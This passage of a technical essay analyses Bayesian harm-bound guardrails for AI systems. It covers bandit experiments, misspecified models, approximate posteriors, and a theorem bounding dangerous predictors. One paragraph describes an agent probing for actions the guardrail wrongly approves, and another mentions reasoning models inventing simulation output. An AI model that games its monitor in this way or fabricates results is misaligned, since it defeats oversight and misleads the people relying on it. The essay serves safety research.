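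Proposition 4.3 gives a version of the bound that avoids the set. This bound is the largest product of posterior weight and predicted harm, divided by δw. When w is 2^(−100), dividing by δw multiplies the product by about 10^32, so the bound is usually far above 1 and rules nothing out.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these ideas on a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses one of several arms and receives a reward. Each of the ten arms had a random list of ten yes-or-no features that the agent could see. A hidden list of the same length determined which features added 1 to an arm's average reward, and each reward also included random noise. The theories were the 1,024 possible hidden lists, and the agent began with equal weight on each.

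If a reward exceeded a certain threshold, the bandit exploded and the episode ended. The most rewarding arms were therefore the most dangerous, as when profit conflicts with safety. Episodes lasted up to 25 steps, and they also ended if the guardrail rejected every arm. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes for each of four types of guardrail, with various limits on the acceptable probability of an explosion:

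| Guardrail | Estimate of harm | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating | The true theory's probability | Almost no deaths at strict limits, many at a limit of 0.1 |
| Posterior prediction | Average over all theories | No deaths at strict limits, frequent deaths at looser ones, and generally less reward than the cheating guardrail |
| Proposition 3.3 | The theory with the largest product of weight and harm | Very conservative |
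| Proposition 4.5 | The most cautious theory in the set | From rejecting almost everything to rejecting very little, depending on α |

The cheating guardrail can work correctly and still allow many deaths at a limit of 0.1, because a 10% risk at each of 25 steps compounds to a 93% chance of an explosion.

With α close to 0, the guardrail based on Proposition 4.5 rejected almost all actions, so there were few deaths and little reward. The reason can be seen at the first step, where the explosion threshold is a reward of about 4.1. For an arm with three features, the probability of an explosion is 2% when averaged over all theories but 13% under the worst theory. A 10% limit would therefore allow this arm if applied to the average, but block it if applied to the worst case. About 95% of arms have at least three features.

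With α close to 1, the guardrail rarely rejected anything and deaths were frequent. Intermediate values gave results similar to those of the posterior prediction, sometimes with less reward and more deaths. So in this test, the cautious set was not clearly better than simple averaging at any setting.

In a separate test, the researchers compared the cautious estimate with the true risk while the agent chose arms at random, with no guardrail and no deaths. For larger values of α, the estimate was too high far more often than the theorem guarantees, but this overall rate came from the less dangerous actions. For actions whose true probability of harm was 0.5, a large α usually gave an estimate that was too low.

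The initial set may be part of the explanation. When all 1,024 theories have equal weight, an α of 0.1 admits only ten of them, chosen by an arbitrary tie-break. The theorem gives no guarantee at that setting. Each theory's prior weight is 1/1,024, so even a δ of 0.01 requires an α below 10^(−5).

The experiment fairly tests how much is lost by being cautious, because the truth was always in the class and the computer could calculate every posterior exactly. A world model would have neither advantage, and its w would be far smaller than 1/1,024.

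### Later guardrails

The guardrail in the 2026 Scientist AI paper by Bengio and colleagues uses the predictor's own estimate of how much an answer would raise the log-odds of harm, rather than the cautious set. This avoids both the search and the extreme caution, but Proposition 4.5 no longer applies. For an averaged estimate r_n, Ville's inequality shows only that the true risk is at most r_n/(δw), which is no more useful than Proposition 4.3 when w is tiny. The paper leaves empirical validation of its measure of caution to future work.

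A related experiment gives some idea of how much Bayesian caution limits an agent in a small, well-defined environment. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) tests agents in a simulated file system, where they can read, write, delete and send files or change permissions. The agent must make an authorised change after getting confirmation. Safety systems called shields learn from 4,000 logged episodes and have to keep the risk of harm below 5%.

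A baseline that treats the estimated probabilities as exact gives unseen hazards zero probability, so it certifies zero risk, yet an adversary causes harm in all 200 repetitions. A Bayesian shield, which keeps some probability on outcomes missing from the log, is as safe as the paper's main method but forbids twice as much (8.3%). The shield's guarantee also depends on its prior, while the main method's guarantee holds whatever the true probabilities are.

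Blocking actions need not make an agent less useful. When a small language model controls the agent, the main shield raises its success rate from 3.3% to 38.7%. The model tends to change permissions before getting confirmation, but when the shield blocks that step and prompts the model again, the model goes back to get the confirmation. This result is encouraging for guardrails in settings with a short list of tools and thousands of relevant records. It does not test Proposition 4.5 or show whether, in a class as large as all computer programs, a cautious set could be small enough to search and permissive enough to use.

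## When the true theory is outside the model class

The bounds that hold at every sample size all depend on w, the prior weight of the true theory. If the model class excludes the true theory, which statisticians call misspecification, w is zero. The error budget ln(1/w) is then infinite, and no positive α is below δw. The coins show what can happen to the posterior in this case.

Suppose the coin came from the third box, which the learner does not know about. It lands heads 65% of the time, so the true risk is 0.35. The log odds on the biased theory then grow by an average of

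0.65 × 0.405 − 0.35 × 0.693 = 0.021 nats per toss.

The posterior therefore converges on the 75% theory, and the estimated harm converges on 0.25. This is below the guardrail's threshold of 0.3, so more data makes this guardrail worse. Its chance of allowing the machine rises from 26% after ten tosses to about 55% after a hundred, 88% after a thousand and more than 99.9% after ten thousand.

### Where the posterior goes instead

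The log odds move towards the biased theory on average because it is closer to the truth. Its KL divergence from the 65% coin is 0.025 nats, against 0.046 for the fair theory, and the difference is the average shift of 0.021 nats per toss. For any two theories, the log odds move on average towards the one with the smaller divergence, whether or not either is true.

Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, prove that under suitable conditions the posterior concentrates near the theories with the least KL divergence from the truth. In the 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues remark that Proposition 3.1 can be adapted by replacing the true theory with the set of theories closest to it. For infinite classes, this substitution needs extra conditions. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*,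 give examples in which prior weight arbitrarily near the closest theory is not enough to make the posterior concentrate there.

One guarantee needs no such conditions. For any theory τ in the class, true or false, the learner's total log loss on any data is at most ln(1/w_τ) above τ's, where w_τ is τ's prior weight. This follows from the argument behind the error budget. But total log loss includes every observation, and most observations have nothing to do with harm.

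### How the closest theory can be wrong about harm

Suppose the true probability of harm is 10^(−4) per observation, and the class contains two false theories. Theory A has the harm rate right but makes small mistakes about everyday events, which cost it 0.002 nats per observation. Theory B is exactly right about everyday events but puts the harm rate at 10^(−6). That mistake costs

10^(−4) × ln(100) + 0.9999 × ln(0.9999/0.999999) ≈ 0.00036 nats.

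| | Theory A | Theory B |
|---|---|---|
| Harm rate (truth: 10^(−4)) | 10^(−4) | 10^(−6) |
| Expected loss on everyday events, 100,000 observations | 200 nats | 0 |
| Expected loss on harm, 100,000 observations | 0 | 36 nats |

If A and B start with equal weight, B leads by about 164 nats after 100,000 observations, or odds of roughly 10^71 to 1, and the learner understates the harm a hundredfold. The data typically contain about ten accidents, whereas B predicted 0.1. Each accident multiplies the odds in favor of A by 100, but the everyday evidence outweighs them. At the average everyday loss, B would still be ahead after 45 accidents. A guardrail that uses the most cautious theory in a credible set would do no better unless its α were small enough to admit a theory with a posterior weight of 10^(−71).

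The example depends on a model class that links the two kinds of prediction. A theory that combined A's harm rate with B's everyday predictions would be true and would outperform both. A designer could also give the harm rate its own parameter, which the learner would estimate from the ten accidents.

So a richer class helps, but if it still omits the truth, it must approximate the truth very closely. Understating a small rate r by a factor of c increases expected log loss by about r × (ln c − 1 + 1/c) nats per observation. Understating a harm rate of 10^(−6) by half adds only about 2 × 10^(−7) nats. The posterior will still favor a theory that makes this mistake if the theory predicts everything else better than its rivals by more than that amount.

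### A mildly wrong linear model

In both examples the posterior at least found the closest theory. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) show that it can fail to do even this at realistic sample sizes, in a problem that looks routine. They describe the main experiment in full in a longer first version with the same title (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014).

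The learner predicts a number Y from up to 50 inputs by averaging over linear models that use different numbers of them. The true value of Y is 0.1 times the sum of the first four inputs, plus random noise, and the other 46 inputs are irrelevant. Each data point has a 50% chance of being "easy", with every input and Y exactly zero. Otherwise it is ordinary, with a noise variance of 1/20. The models' only false assumption is that the noise has the same variance at every point. The closest theory in the class uses only the four relevant inputs, with the right coefficients and a noise variance of 1/40, the average over both kinds of point.

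Across 30 runs, the posterior favoured models with many irrelevant inputs. Over the first hundred observations, its average squared error was about three times that of the closest theory. It was also overconfident, in that its predicted errors were smaller than its actual errors. In a control experiment with equal noise everywhere, the same Bayesian method did very well, and raising the maximum number of inputs from 50 to 100 made no difference.

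With the easy points included, the posterior eventually recovered, but it took much longer with 100 possible inputs than with 50. Grünwald and van Ommen infer that it would never recover with infinitely many. They do not prove this, although Grünwald and John Langford had earlier proved such a failure in a related, more artificial classification problem.

Points that lie exactly on the correct line can do so much damage because a theory that assumes little noise assigns them a very high probability density. Such a theory must also pass close to the ordinary points, which it can do by using irrelevant inputs to fit their random errors. Many different theories do this, and their predictions agree at the easy points but differ at the ordinary ones. Their average therefore has a narrow predictive distribution at zero and a wider one elsewhere, which resembles the true pattern of noise better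 than any single theory in the class does. The average has a good log loss, as the surviving guarantee requires, although the individual theories are poor and the average's central predictions have large squared errors.

Grünwald and van Ommen call the set-up "evilly chosen", and the effect shrinks when the easy points have a little noise. The effect may still matter in practice, because the 2017 paper cites tests on several real datasets where a modified version of Bayes' rule did substantially better than the standard one.

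### Learning more slowly

The modification raises each likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate, before updating. Setting η = 1 gives Bayes' rule, and setting η = 0 leaves the prior unchanged. With η = 0.5, a head would multiply the odds on the biased coin by 1.22 instead of 1.5.

The right η depends on the unknown truth, so Grünwald devised SafeBayes to choose it from the data. For each candidate η, SafeBayes predicts every observation from the earlier ones. It scores the theories individually and averages their losses, whereas ordinary Bayesian scoring averages the predictions first. Bad theories therefore get no credit for predicting well only when averaged together. In one version of the experiment, with a hundred data points, SafeBayes chose an η of about 0.4 and predicted well. SafeBayes did far better than standard Bayes when the model was wrong and usually only slightly worse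 when it was right.

The theory behind the method is more limited than these results. Grünwald and van Ommen write in the 2017 paper's supplement that a 2012 theorem shows SafeBayes concentrates on the closest theory if the prior puts enough weight near it and if no theory's likelihood can exceed another's by more than a fixed factor. The theorem applies to an average of all the posteriors so far, not to the latest one. The linear models in the experiment break the condition on likelihoods, and Grünwald and van Ommen say that relying on the method more widely takes "a leap of faith".

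Even a complete proof would guarantee convergence only to the closest theory, which is theory B when the harm rate is 10^(−4). After 100,000 observations, an η of 0.1 would cut B's lead from 164 nats to 16, which still leaves odds of about 13 million to 1 in B's favour.

A designer can instead replace the likelihood with a measure of loss for the task, such as a penalty for misjudging a harm. With the right η, this generalised posterior converges on the predictor that is best by that measure. However, someone has to choose the measure, and a general-purpose world model has many tasks. Grünwald and van Ommen see severe limits when a learner has several unrelated tasks, because the best predictor for one may be poor for another.

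### Confident answers from a wrong class

A Bayesian system can become confident in one theory even when all its theories are bad, as a simple example from Grünwald and van Ommen shows. A learner believes that a coin lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time, but the coin is fair, so both theories are equally wrong. Each head multiplies the odds on the 80% theory by four and each tail divides them by four. After 10,000 tosses, there is a 32% chance that the numbers of heads and tails differ by at least 100. In that case, the learner favors one of the theories, determined purely by chance, by at least 10^60 to 1.

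Credible sets can also fail. A 95% credible interval contains 95% of the posterior weight. If the model is simple and contains the truth, then with enough data the interval also covers the true value in about 95% of repeated experiments.

Suppose a web archive holds ten copies of every result from a series of product tests. The learner treats all the records as independent, because no theory in its class allows for copies. Its estimate of the failure rate is still right on average, but it counts each result ten times, so its intervals are too narrow by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. A "95%" interval covers the true rate only 46% of the time, and collecting more tests does not improve that figure. A guardrail that abstains when its interval is wide will abstain too rarely.

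In this case the posterior still converges on the correct failure rate, and only its stated uncertainty is wrong. Lowering η to 0.1 would correct the uncertainty, but we can choose that value only because we know about the ten copies. Grünwald and van Ommen consider it an open problem whether credible sets around the closest theory have any general meaning.

### Does a class of all programs contain the truth?

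These failures would disappear in the limit of infinite data if the model class contained the true theory and the conditions of a consistency theorem held. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues defend the assumption that the class contains the true theory by pointing to its breadth, since it should include every known scientific model. They argue that overlapping theories, such as physics and chemistry, can coexist within one causal model even though they describe the same events in different terms.

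The breadth of the class of all programs is a considerable advantage, because it includes linear models with two levels of noise, theories in which records are copies, and coins that land heads 65% of the time. But known scientific models are approximations, and the paper requires some causal model to match the true distribution about everything. The defence therefore also needs the premise that a program can describe the world exactly.

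A close approximation is often enough for average prediction. If observations are independent and a program with prior weight w has a KL divergence of ε from the truth, the learner's total expected KL error over n predictions is at most ln(1/w) + nε. With a 1,000-bit program, an ε of 0.0001 and a million predictions, the total is at most 793 nats, or less than 0.001 per prediction. But theory B is also within 0.001 nats of the truth. A bound of this size cannot exclude a hundredfold error about a harm that occurs once in 10,000 observations.

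A more basic objection is that the predictor is part of the world it has to model. Suppose it makes predictions by running every theory in its class. A complete theory of the world in that class would have to reproduce the predictor's computation, which includes running that same theory. This regress never ends, so no finite computation can carry it out.

The problem also appears in small cases, such as a bell wired to ring exactly when the predictor gives ringing a probability of 0.5 or less. Any probability the predictor gives will be off by at least 0.5, because the bell responds to it.

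Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that being part of the world "poses certain modeling difficulties" for the predictor, and they offer a partial solution. Their theories treat a released answer as an outside intervention, so a theory can take the answer as given without computing it. The surrounding software then searches for an answer that would remain correct after its release. A price forecast, for example, should allow for how the market will react to it. When no such answer exists, the software can choose the one that comes closest or withhold the answer. In the bell example, the closest answer is 0.5, although the bell is certain to ring once that answer is released.

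This deals with many effects of the predictor's own answers, but the class still lacks a complete theory of the world, because the world contains the predictor's hardware and other computers that may be just as powerful. The omission probably matters little for a bridge or a chemical reaction, but it could matter much more when the possible harm depends on what another advanced AI system will do.

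### Checking the assumption

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* raises the separate problem of verifying realizability. In an open-ended setting, it argues, verifying that the class contains a theory accurate enough about harm is effectively the same as verifying that the system's world model is adequate, which is the safety problem the harm bound was meant to solve. The post adds that the bound has "no graceful degradation" when realizability fails.

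The circularity can be avoided. Realizability means that the true theory is on the list, and people can sometimes justify that assumption without knowing which theory is true. In the coin example, someone could inspect the boxes and confirm that they hold only two kinds of coin, without knowing which kind is on the table. Similarly, an argument that physics is computable would justify the assumption for the class of all programs.

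However, such a large class gives most theories a tiny prior weight, so the harm bound blocks almost everything. To make the bound useful, designers need a much smaller class, which they can't defend by saying it contains every program. They need specific evidence that it includes the relevant ways of causing harm. The objection is therefore largely right for the classes where the bound would be practical, except in narrow domains that people can inspect thoroughly.

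### Would partial theories be enough?

In the open problems of their 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues suggest a bound that needs only partial explanations. People similarly consider dangerous decisions by coming up with cautious accounts of what could go wrong, without a theory of the entire world. A bound based on partial explanations might avoid the requirement that one theory in the class be correct about everything. It would also be easier to compute, since a full theory is too large to search for efficiently.

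The idea is plausible. To predict that two industrial wastes will produce a toxic gas, a theory needs some chemistry but does not need to model the weather or the price of steel. A theory used as a guardrail also need not be exactly right, as long as it does not understate the harm.

Partial theories are hard to weigh against data. Bayes' rule needs each theory to assign a probability to the observations, which depend partly on whatever the theory leaves out. The modeler has to treat those omitted factors as noise, and the assumptions about that noise may be wrong. In the linear experiment, the class contained the right relationship between the inputs and Y, which one could call a correct partial theory, but a mistake about the noise was enough to lead the posterior away from it. SafeBayes recovered that relationship, so the problem may have solutions, though the 2024 paper leaves a bound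 for partial theories to future work.

### Comparing the data with simulated data

A posterior only compares theories in the class with one another. To find out whether they are all bad, statisticians use posterior predictive checks. The procedure is as follows:

1. Draw a theory at random according to its posterior weight.

2. Use it to simulate a dataset of the same size as the real one.

3. Calculate some summary of the simulated data, such as the number of accidents.

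4. Repeat this many times and see whether the real dataset's summary would be unusual among the simulated ones.

The check easily detects that theory B is wrong about harm. Datasets of 100,000 observations simulated from B contain 0.1 accidents on average, while the real dataset contains about ten. Under B, the probability of ten or more accidents is about 2.5 × 10^(−17). These are the same data that made the learner nearly certain of B over A.

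This success depends on someone deciding to count accidents. If the analyst summarised only everyday events, B would pass, because it predicts those correctly. A check can also be useless if the model automatically matches the summary. For example, a learner might allow any bias from 0 to 1 but assume that tosses are independent, when the real sequence alternates perfectly between heads and tails. After a hundred tosses the learner predicts about 50% heads, so the simulated datasets match the real one on the share of heads. The longest run of identical results exposes the mistake, because it is one in the real data and at least four in almost every simulated sequence.

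SafeBayes can provide a further warning. If it chooses a learning rate well below 1, that is a sign that the model cannot be right as it stands. But Grünwald and van Ommen explain that it chooses a low rate only when the posterior fails to concentrate, so a posterior that settles quickly on theory B would not trigger the warning.

Neither method can rule out misspecification, because a false theory may fit every summary the analyst has tried. Checks are weakest for rare harms. The one-in-a-million accident will probably not occur in 100,000 trials. If it doesn't, a theory that puts its rate at 10^(−8) passes the checks, even though it understates the risk by a factor of 100, as theory B does.

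## When the posterior is only approximated

The failures described so far occur in the exact posterior. A guardrail would use the computed posterior Q, which adds further errors. Premise 4 is that these errors are small on the guardrail's queries.

### Why exact inference is out of reach

Updating the probabilities of two theories about a coin takes a few multiplications, but for richer models the work can grow exponentially with the number of variables. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that computing exact probabilities is NP-hard in belief networks, where each variable depends on a few others through a known probability rule. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as thousands of well-known puzzles and planning problems for which nobody has found a method that is always fast.

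A logic puzzle with n true-or-false variables and a list of conditions shows why. A network can represent the puzzle by setting each variable with a fair coin toss and adding a final variable S that is true if the tosses satisfy every condition. The probability that S is true is the number of solutions divided by 2^n, so anyone who can calculate it knows whether the puzzle has a solution. With 300 variables, checking every combination of values takes about 10^90 steps.

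Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed in 1993 that approximation is NP-hard too. If we had a fast method whose estimates of conditional probabilities were always off by less than 0.5, we could use it to solve the puzzle. We would first estimate the probability that the first variable is true, given that S is true. If the estimate is above 0.5, we fix the variable as true, and otherwise as false. Because the error is less than 0.5, this choice never eliminates the last solution. Repeating the step for each variable solves the puzzle in n steps, if it has a solution.

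A query to a Scientist AI predictor could describe such a puzzle. So unless every NP problem can be solved quickly, no fast predictor can stay within 0.5 of P_n on every query. These results concern the worst case. The queries used in a guardrail may be much easier, but showing this would require evidence about those queries.

### How approximations go wrong

Sampling methods move through the space of theories in small random steps, following rules that make the time spent in each region proportional to its posterior weight in the long run. An actual run may be too short to reach those proportions. Suppose 60% of the posterior weight is on theories that predict an action is harmless and 40% is on theories that predict it is harmful, and a wide region of theories with very little weight separates the two groups. A sampler that starts in the first group and never reaches the second will estimate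 the probability of harm as 0 instead of 0.4.

Even with perfect samples from the posterior, a search for the most cautious theory can miss theories that have little weight. If the theories that predict a catastrophe have a total weight of 0.001, there is a 49% chance that 720 independent samples include none of them.

Variational methods instead choose a simple family of distributions and find the member with the smallest KL divergence from the posterior. A common choice for neural networks is a factorised Gaussian, which treats every weight as independent of the others (*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, 2026).

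Two variables are enough to show the cost. Let the exact posterior be a Gaussian in which x₁ and x₂ each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. If the factorised fit gives each variable a variance of s, its divergence from the posterior is

KL = s/0.19 − ln s + ½ ln 0.19 − 1,

where 0.19 is 1 − 0.9². The derivative, 1/0.19 − 1/s, is zero at s = 0.19. The fit therefore reports a variance of 0.19 where the true one is 1. This is the variance that x₁ would have if someone already knew x₂. A wider fit would put probability on combinations such as a high x₁ with a low x₂, which the posterior considers very unlikely, and the divergence penalises that heavily.

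If harm occurs when x₁ exceeds 2, its probability is 2.3% under the posterior but about 2 in a million under the fit, 10,000 times too low. The factorised fit understates the variance of x₁ + x₂ (0.38 instead of 3.8) but overstates the variance of x₁ − x₂ (0.38 instead of 0.2). A neural network's predictions depend on many such combinations. *Accelerating Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that variational fits tend to overestimate the uncertainty of network predictions, and that this uncertainty often fails to grow where data are sparse. An operator therefore can't correct the fit by widening every interval by the same factor.

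A third approach is to train a network to do the inference. The trainers draw theories from a prior, simulate data from each, and reward the network for predicting the next observation. The best possible predictor then outputs the exact posterior prediction. *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context* (Kang, Lee and Cheng, 2026) proves error bounds for a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, on a standard regression problem. The proof constructs suitable weights, so it shows that a good network exists but doesn't show that training will find it.

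Experiments suggest that training often finds a close approximation to the posterior, at least for small problems. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, trained small transformers on tasks with known posteriors. In one task, a hidden process moves among five states and emits a symbol at each step. After training on sequences of 20 symbols, the network's uncertainty about the next symbol, measured as entropy, differed from the exact value by an average of 0.000075 bits. On sequences of 50, the error was 0.029 bits, still small but about 380 times larger.

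Matching entropy is a weak test on its own, because a coin predictor that swapped the probabilities of heads and tails would pass it. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also compared whole distributions at the training length, where the average divergence was below 0.001 nats. These networks do worse outside their training conditions. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) cites work in which transformers track exact Bayesian predictors on the families of problems they trained on, but diverge from those predictors on other families.

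### The assumption that Q converges

In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues deal with the gap between Q and P_n mainly by assuming that it closes. Assumption 4.13 concerns the queries that the system will receive in deployment, which follow some distribution λ_n. It posits that there are tolerances δ_t, shrinking to zero as training continues, such that the share of queries with

|Q_t − P_n| > δ_t

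also goes to zero.

Proposition 4.14 then derives epistemic caution. A failure of caution at level ρ is a query on which Q is within ρ/2 of certainty while P_n is more than ρ away from it. (In the earlier example of 5% against 10%, ρ is 0.1.) The gap between Q and P_n exceeds ρ/2 on any such query. Once δ_t drops below ρ/2, every failure therefore has a gap above δ_t, and the share of queries with such a gap goes to zero. The proof is correct, but its conclusion adds little to what was already assumed.

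The assumption doesn't conflict with the hardness results, because the training time it needs could be exponential. It therefore gives no reason to expect a small gap at any particular budget.

To support this claim at a given budget, someone would need to sample deployment queries at random, obtain the value of P_n on each, and count how often the approximation differs from it by more than the guardrail's margin. If 300 queries show no such gap, the true rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to one in a million takes about three million queries with no such gap. Repeating the test at several budgets would show whether the gap shrinks as the budget grows.

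Nobody can compute the values of P_n for a world model. An ordinary training loss can't substitute for them, because nobody knows its lowest attainable value. A log loss of 0.693 nats per toss is the best possible on the fair coin but 0.131 nats too high on the biased one. If the objective were instead the average squared gap between Q and P_n, a value of 0.0001 would mean that at most 1% of training queries had a gap above 0.1. Bengio and colleagues require an objective that equals zero only at P_n, but they don't give a formula for one that people could evaluate.

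Deployment queries may also depend on the predictor. An agent looking for actions that the guardrail will allow adapts its queries to Q's mistakes, whereas λ_n stays fixed as training proceeds. If Q wrongly approves each variant of a harmful action with independent probability 1 in 10,000, an agent that tries 10,000 variants has a 63% chance of getting at least one through.

### A bound on dangerous predictors

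Bengio and colleagues also prove Theorem 5.26, which holds at every step of training. It concerns the danger that training produces a predictor whose errors combine to cause some harmful event H. A predictor counts as dangerous if deploying it behind its guardrail raises the log-odds of H under P_n by more than A_safe.

Training starts from random weights, so it could produce many different predictors. Let ν_t be their distribution after t steps, with ν_0 the distribution at the start. The theorem sorts predictors into loss bands, each containing those with nearly the same value of the training objective. Two quantities then matter:

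- R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band at the start of training.

- C_bad is a limit on how much training can multiply that fraction, in any band and at any step.

The theorem states that

ν_t(dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

For the proof, split the probability of danger across the bands:

ν_t(dangerous) = Σ ν_t(dangerous | band) × ν_t(band).

C_bad is defined so that training multiplies the dangerous fraction of each band by at most C_bad, and that fraction starts at no more than R_shell. The probabilities of the bands add up to 1, so the total probability of a dangerous result is at most C_bad × R_shell. For example, if at most three predictors in a billion are dangerous in any band and training multiplies that fraction by at most 20, the probability of a dangerous result is at most 6 in 100 million, whichever bands training reaches.

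Bengio and colleagues argue that R_shell should be small because serious harm needs many coordinated mistakes. Their example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that would have to misjudge 100 exchanges with each of 100 users. If each mistake had a 1% probability and all were independent, the probability of making all 10,000 would be 10^(−20,000). They add that the theorem does not assume independence.

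Independence matters a great deal here because a neural network's mistakes often share a cause. A predictor that fails to recognise growing emotional dependence as harmful could misjudge all 10,000 exchanges for that one reason. If 1% of the predictors in some band have this flaw and it is enough to make them dangerous, R_shell is at least 0.01. According to the paper's Appendix B, the rarity argument can fail in this way if harmful errors lie along directions in which predictors can vary without changing their loss.

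For C_bad, the argument is that training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers, so it gives dangerous predictors no direct advantage. That removes one cause of concentration, but others could remain. Appendix B suggests testing whether features visible to the optimiser, such as gradients, predict which predictors in a band are dangerous. The theorem formally requires only that C_bad be finite, but if C_bad is as large as 1/R_shell, the bound is 1 and therefore uninformative.

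Both factors are hard to measure. A random network almost never has a loss as low as a trained one, just as a random guesser gets all of 1,000 yes-or-no questions right with probability 2^(−1000). We therefore can't learn about the bands where training ends by drawing random networks. Bengio and colleagues propose searching deliberately for dangerous predictors and using sampling methods from statistical physics. They state that neither factor can be computed directly in practice, and that such probes can show that R_shell is not small but cannot, on their own, certify that it is.

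Even if both factors were tiny, premise 4 would need separate support. A predictor can be far from P_n on many queries without being dangerous in the theorem's sense, as long as its errors do not combine to bring about H.

### How far neural posteriors are from exact ones

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues made the most thorough direct measurement in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021). They ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a sampling method that is exact in the limit, on networks of a practical design. For one set of small photographs in ten categories, this took as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes through the training data. They then compared HMC with methods that need less computation, on clean images and on images with added noise, blur and other corruptions.

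| Method | Distance from HMC, clean | Distance from HMC, corrupted | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC (one run against the other two) | 0.074 | 0.133 | 89.6% | 70.9% |
| Closest cheaper sampler | 0.099 | 0.194 | 89.6% | 76.4% |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 0.115 | 0.220 | 88.5% | 77.0% |
| Factorised variational fit | 0.136 | 0.245 | 86.5% | 75.4% |
| Single network | 0.190 | 0.334 | 83.4% | 71.0% |

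The distance is the average total variation. All the distances are far above the 0.02 margin from the earlier coin example, and they grow by 75% or more on the corrupted images. The reference is also imperfect, since its own runs differ by 0.074. Izmailov and colleagues explain that, in general, nobody can guarantee that such a sampler has converged, because a region it has not found may always hold most of the posterior weight.

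A small gap between Q and P_n helps prediction only where P_n is itself accurate. On clean images, HMC with all its runs combined beat the other methods in both accuracy and log-likelihood. On corrupted images, its accuracy was the lowest in the table, below that of methods that approximated the posterior less closely.

Earlier work had suggested a more basic problem. In 2020, Florian Wenzel and colleagues found that networks predicted better with a "cold" posterior, which is sharper than Bayes' rule prescribes. This is the opposite of the slower learning that helped with the misspecified linear models. Izmailov and colleagues traced the effect largely to data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of each image. Sommer and Rügamer's *Position* (2026) likewise attributes much of it to augmentation and the choice of likelihood, not to a flaw in the posterior.

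Sampling has also become much faster. According to Sommer and Rügamer, it now takes about as long as the initial training, where it once took 10 or 100 times longer. In the comparisons they collect on networks with 11 to 73 million parameters, sampling matched or beat the alternatives. For a language model with 218 million trainable parameters, it was better at recognising unfamiliar inputs (a score of 0.95 against 0.80) but slightly worse at predicting English text. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2026) reports better predictions from sampling in networks of about 700 parameters, using 25% more computation than an ensemble.

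These results make Bayesian methods more attractive, but they measure predictive quality, not distance from P_n. Many of the new samplers skip a correction step needed for exact sampling because it is too slow in high dimensions. *From Global to Local* (2025) tests samplers on models of up to about 100 million parameters and finds that they capture real information about the posterior near a trained network. It also notes that no theoretical guarantee covers the posterior as a whole, which is the subject of premise 4.

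### Do language models update as Bayesians?

LawZero may build its first guardrails by fine-tuning existing language models, so it matters how closely these models follow Bayes' rule. One test uses the martingale property from the proof of Doob's theorem, that a Bayesian's expected change in belief is zero. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Falck and colleagues in which language models violated this property on simple synthetic data. *Martingale Score* (2025) measures violations by testing whether a model's initial belief predicts the direction in which that belief later changes. If a model that leans towards a claim tends to lean further towards it after reasoning, the reasoning is entrenching the belief.

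*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) finds that larger models in five families update more consistently with Bayes' rule. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, show how much reasoning and tools can improve this updating. In their main test, a model receives a description of a fictional world with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments, along with the prior and every probability rule. It then chooses experiments and updates its beliefs after each result.

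Without step-by-step reasoning, every model ended with at least 0.3 less probability on the true class than an exact Bayesian agent that chose its own experiments. With reasoning, newer models came very close to the exact posterior, and one matched the Bayesian agent's performance throughout. In a harder version with no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for a simulation but could not run one, and reasoning models sometimes made up the simulation's output. Once Gemini 2.5 Pro could run code, it wrote a working simulation and its divergence fell almost to zero.

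That is encouraging for problems that someone can write down in full. No prompt can supply both the prior and the data for P_n, because the prior covers a vast class of theories and the data are an entire training set.

Filbry and colleagues also asked models for the probabilities of related events. When they asked in separate conversations, the answers broke the laws of probability in more than half the cases for almost every combination of model and law. Within a single conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke them in 10% of cases and the more recent Gemma 4 in one case out of 30. If a guardrail that handles each query separately puts the probability of harm at 0.2 in one conversation and the probability of no harm at 0.6 in another, the second answer implies a 0.4 probability of harm. Whether the action passes a threshold of 0.3 then depends on how the question was worded.

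Coherence is necessary for premise 4, but it isn't enough. A learner who starts at 99 to 1 against the coin being biased is just as coherent as one who starts at even odds.

### Simulation-based calibration

Statisticians can test an approximation without knowing the exact posterior. In simulation-based calibration, they create problems whose answers they know:

1. Draw a parameter value from the prior.

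2. Simulate a dataset using that value.

3. Run the approximation on the dataset and draw, say, nine values from the computed posterior.

4. Count how many of the nine are below the original value. This count, from 0 to 9, is the rank.

5. Repeat many times and plot how often each rank occurs.

With an exact posterior, the original value and the nine draws all come from the same distribution once the data are given. The original is therefore equally likely to take any place in the order, and the histogram should be flat apart from chance variation. For the factorised fit with a variance of 0.19, the expected counts for x₁ in 1,000 repetitions are very different:

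| Rank | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Factorised fit | 265 | 80 | 58 | 50 | 47 | 47 | 50 | 58 | 80 | 265 |

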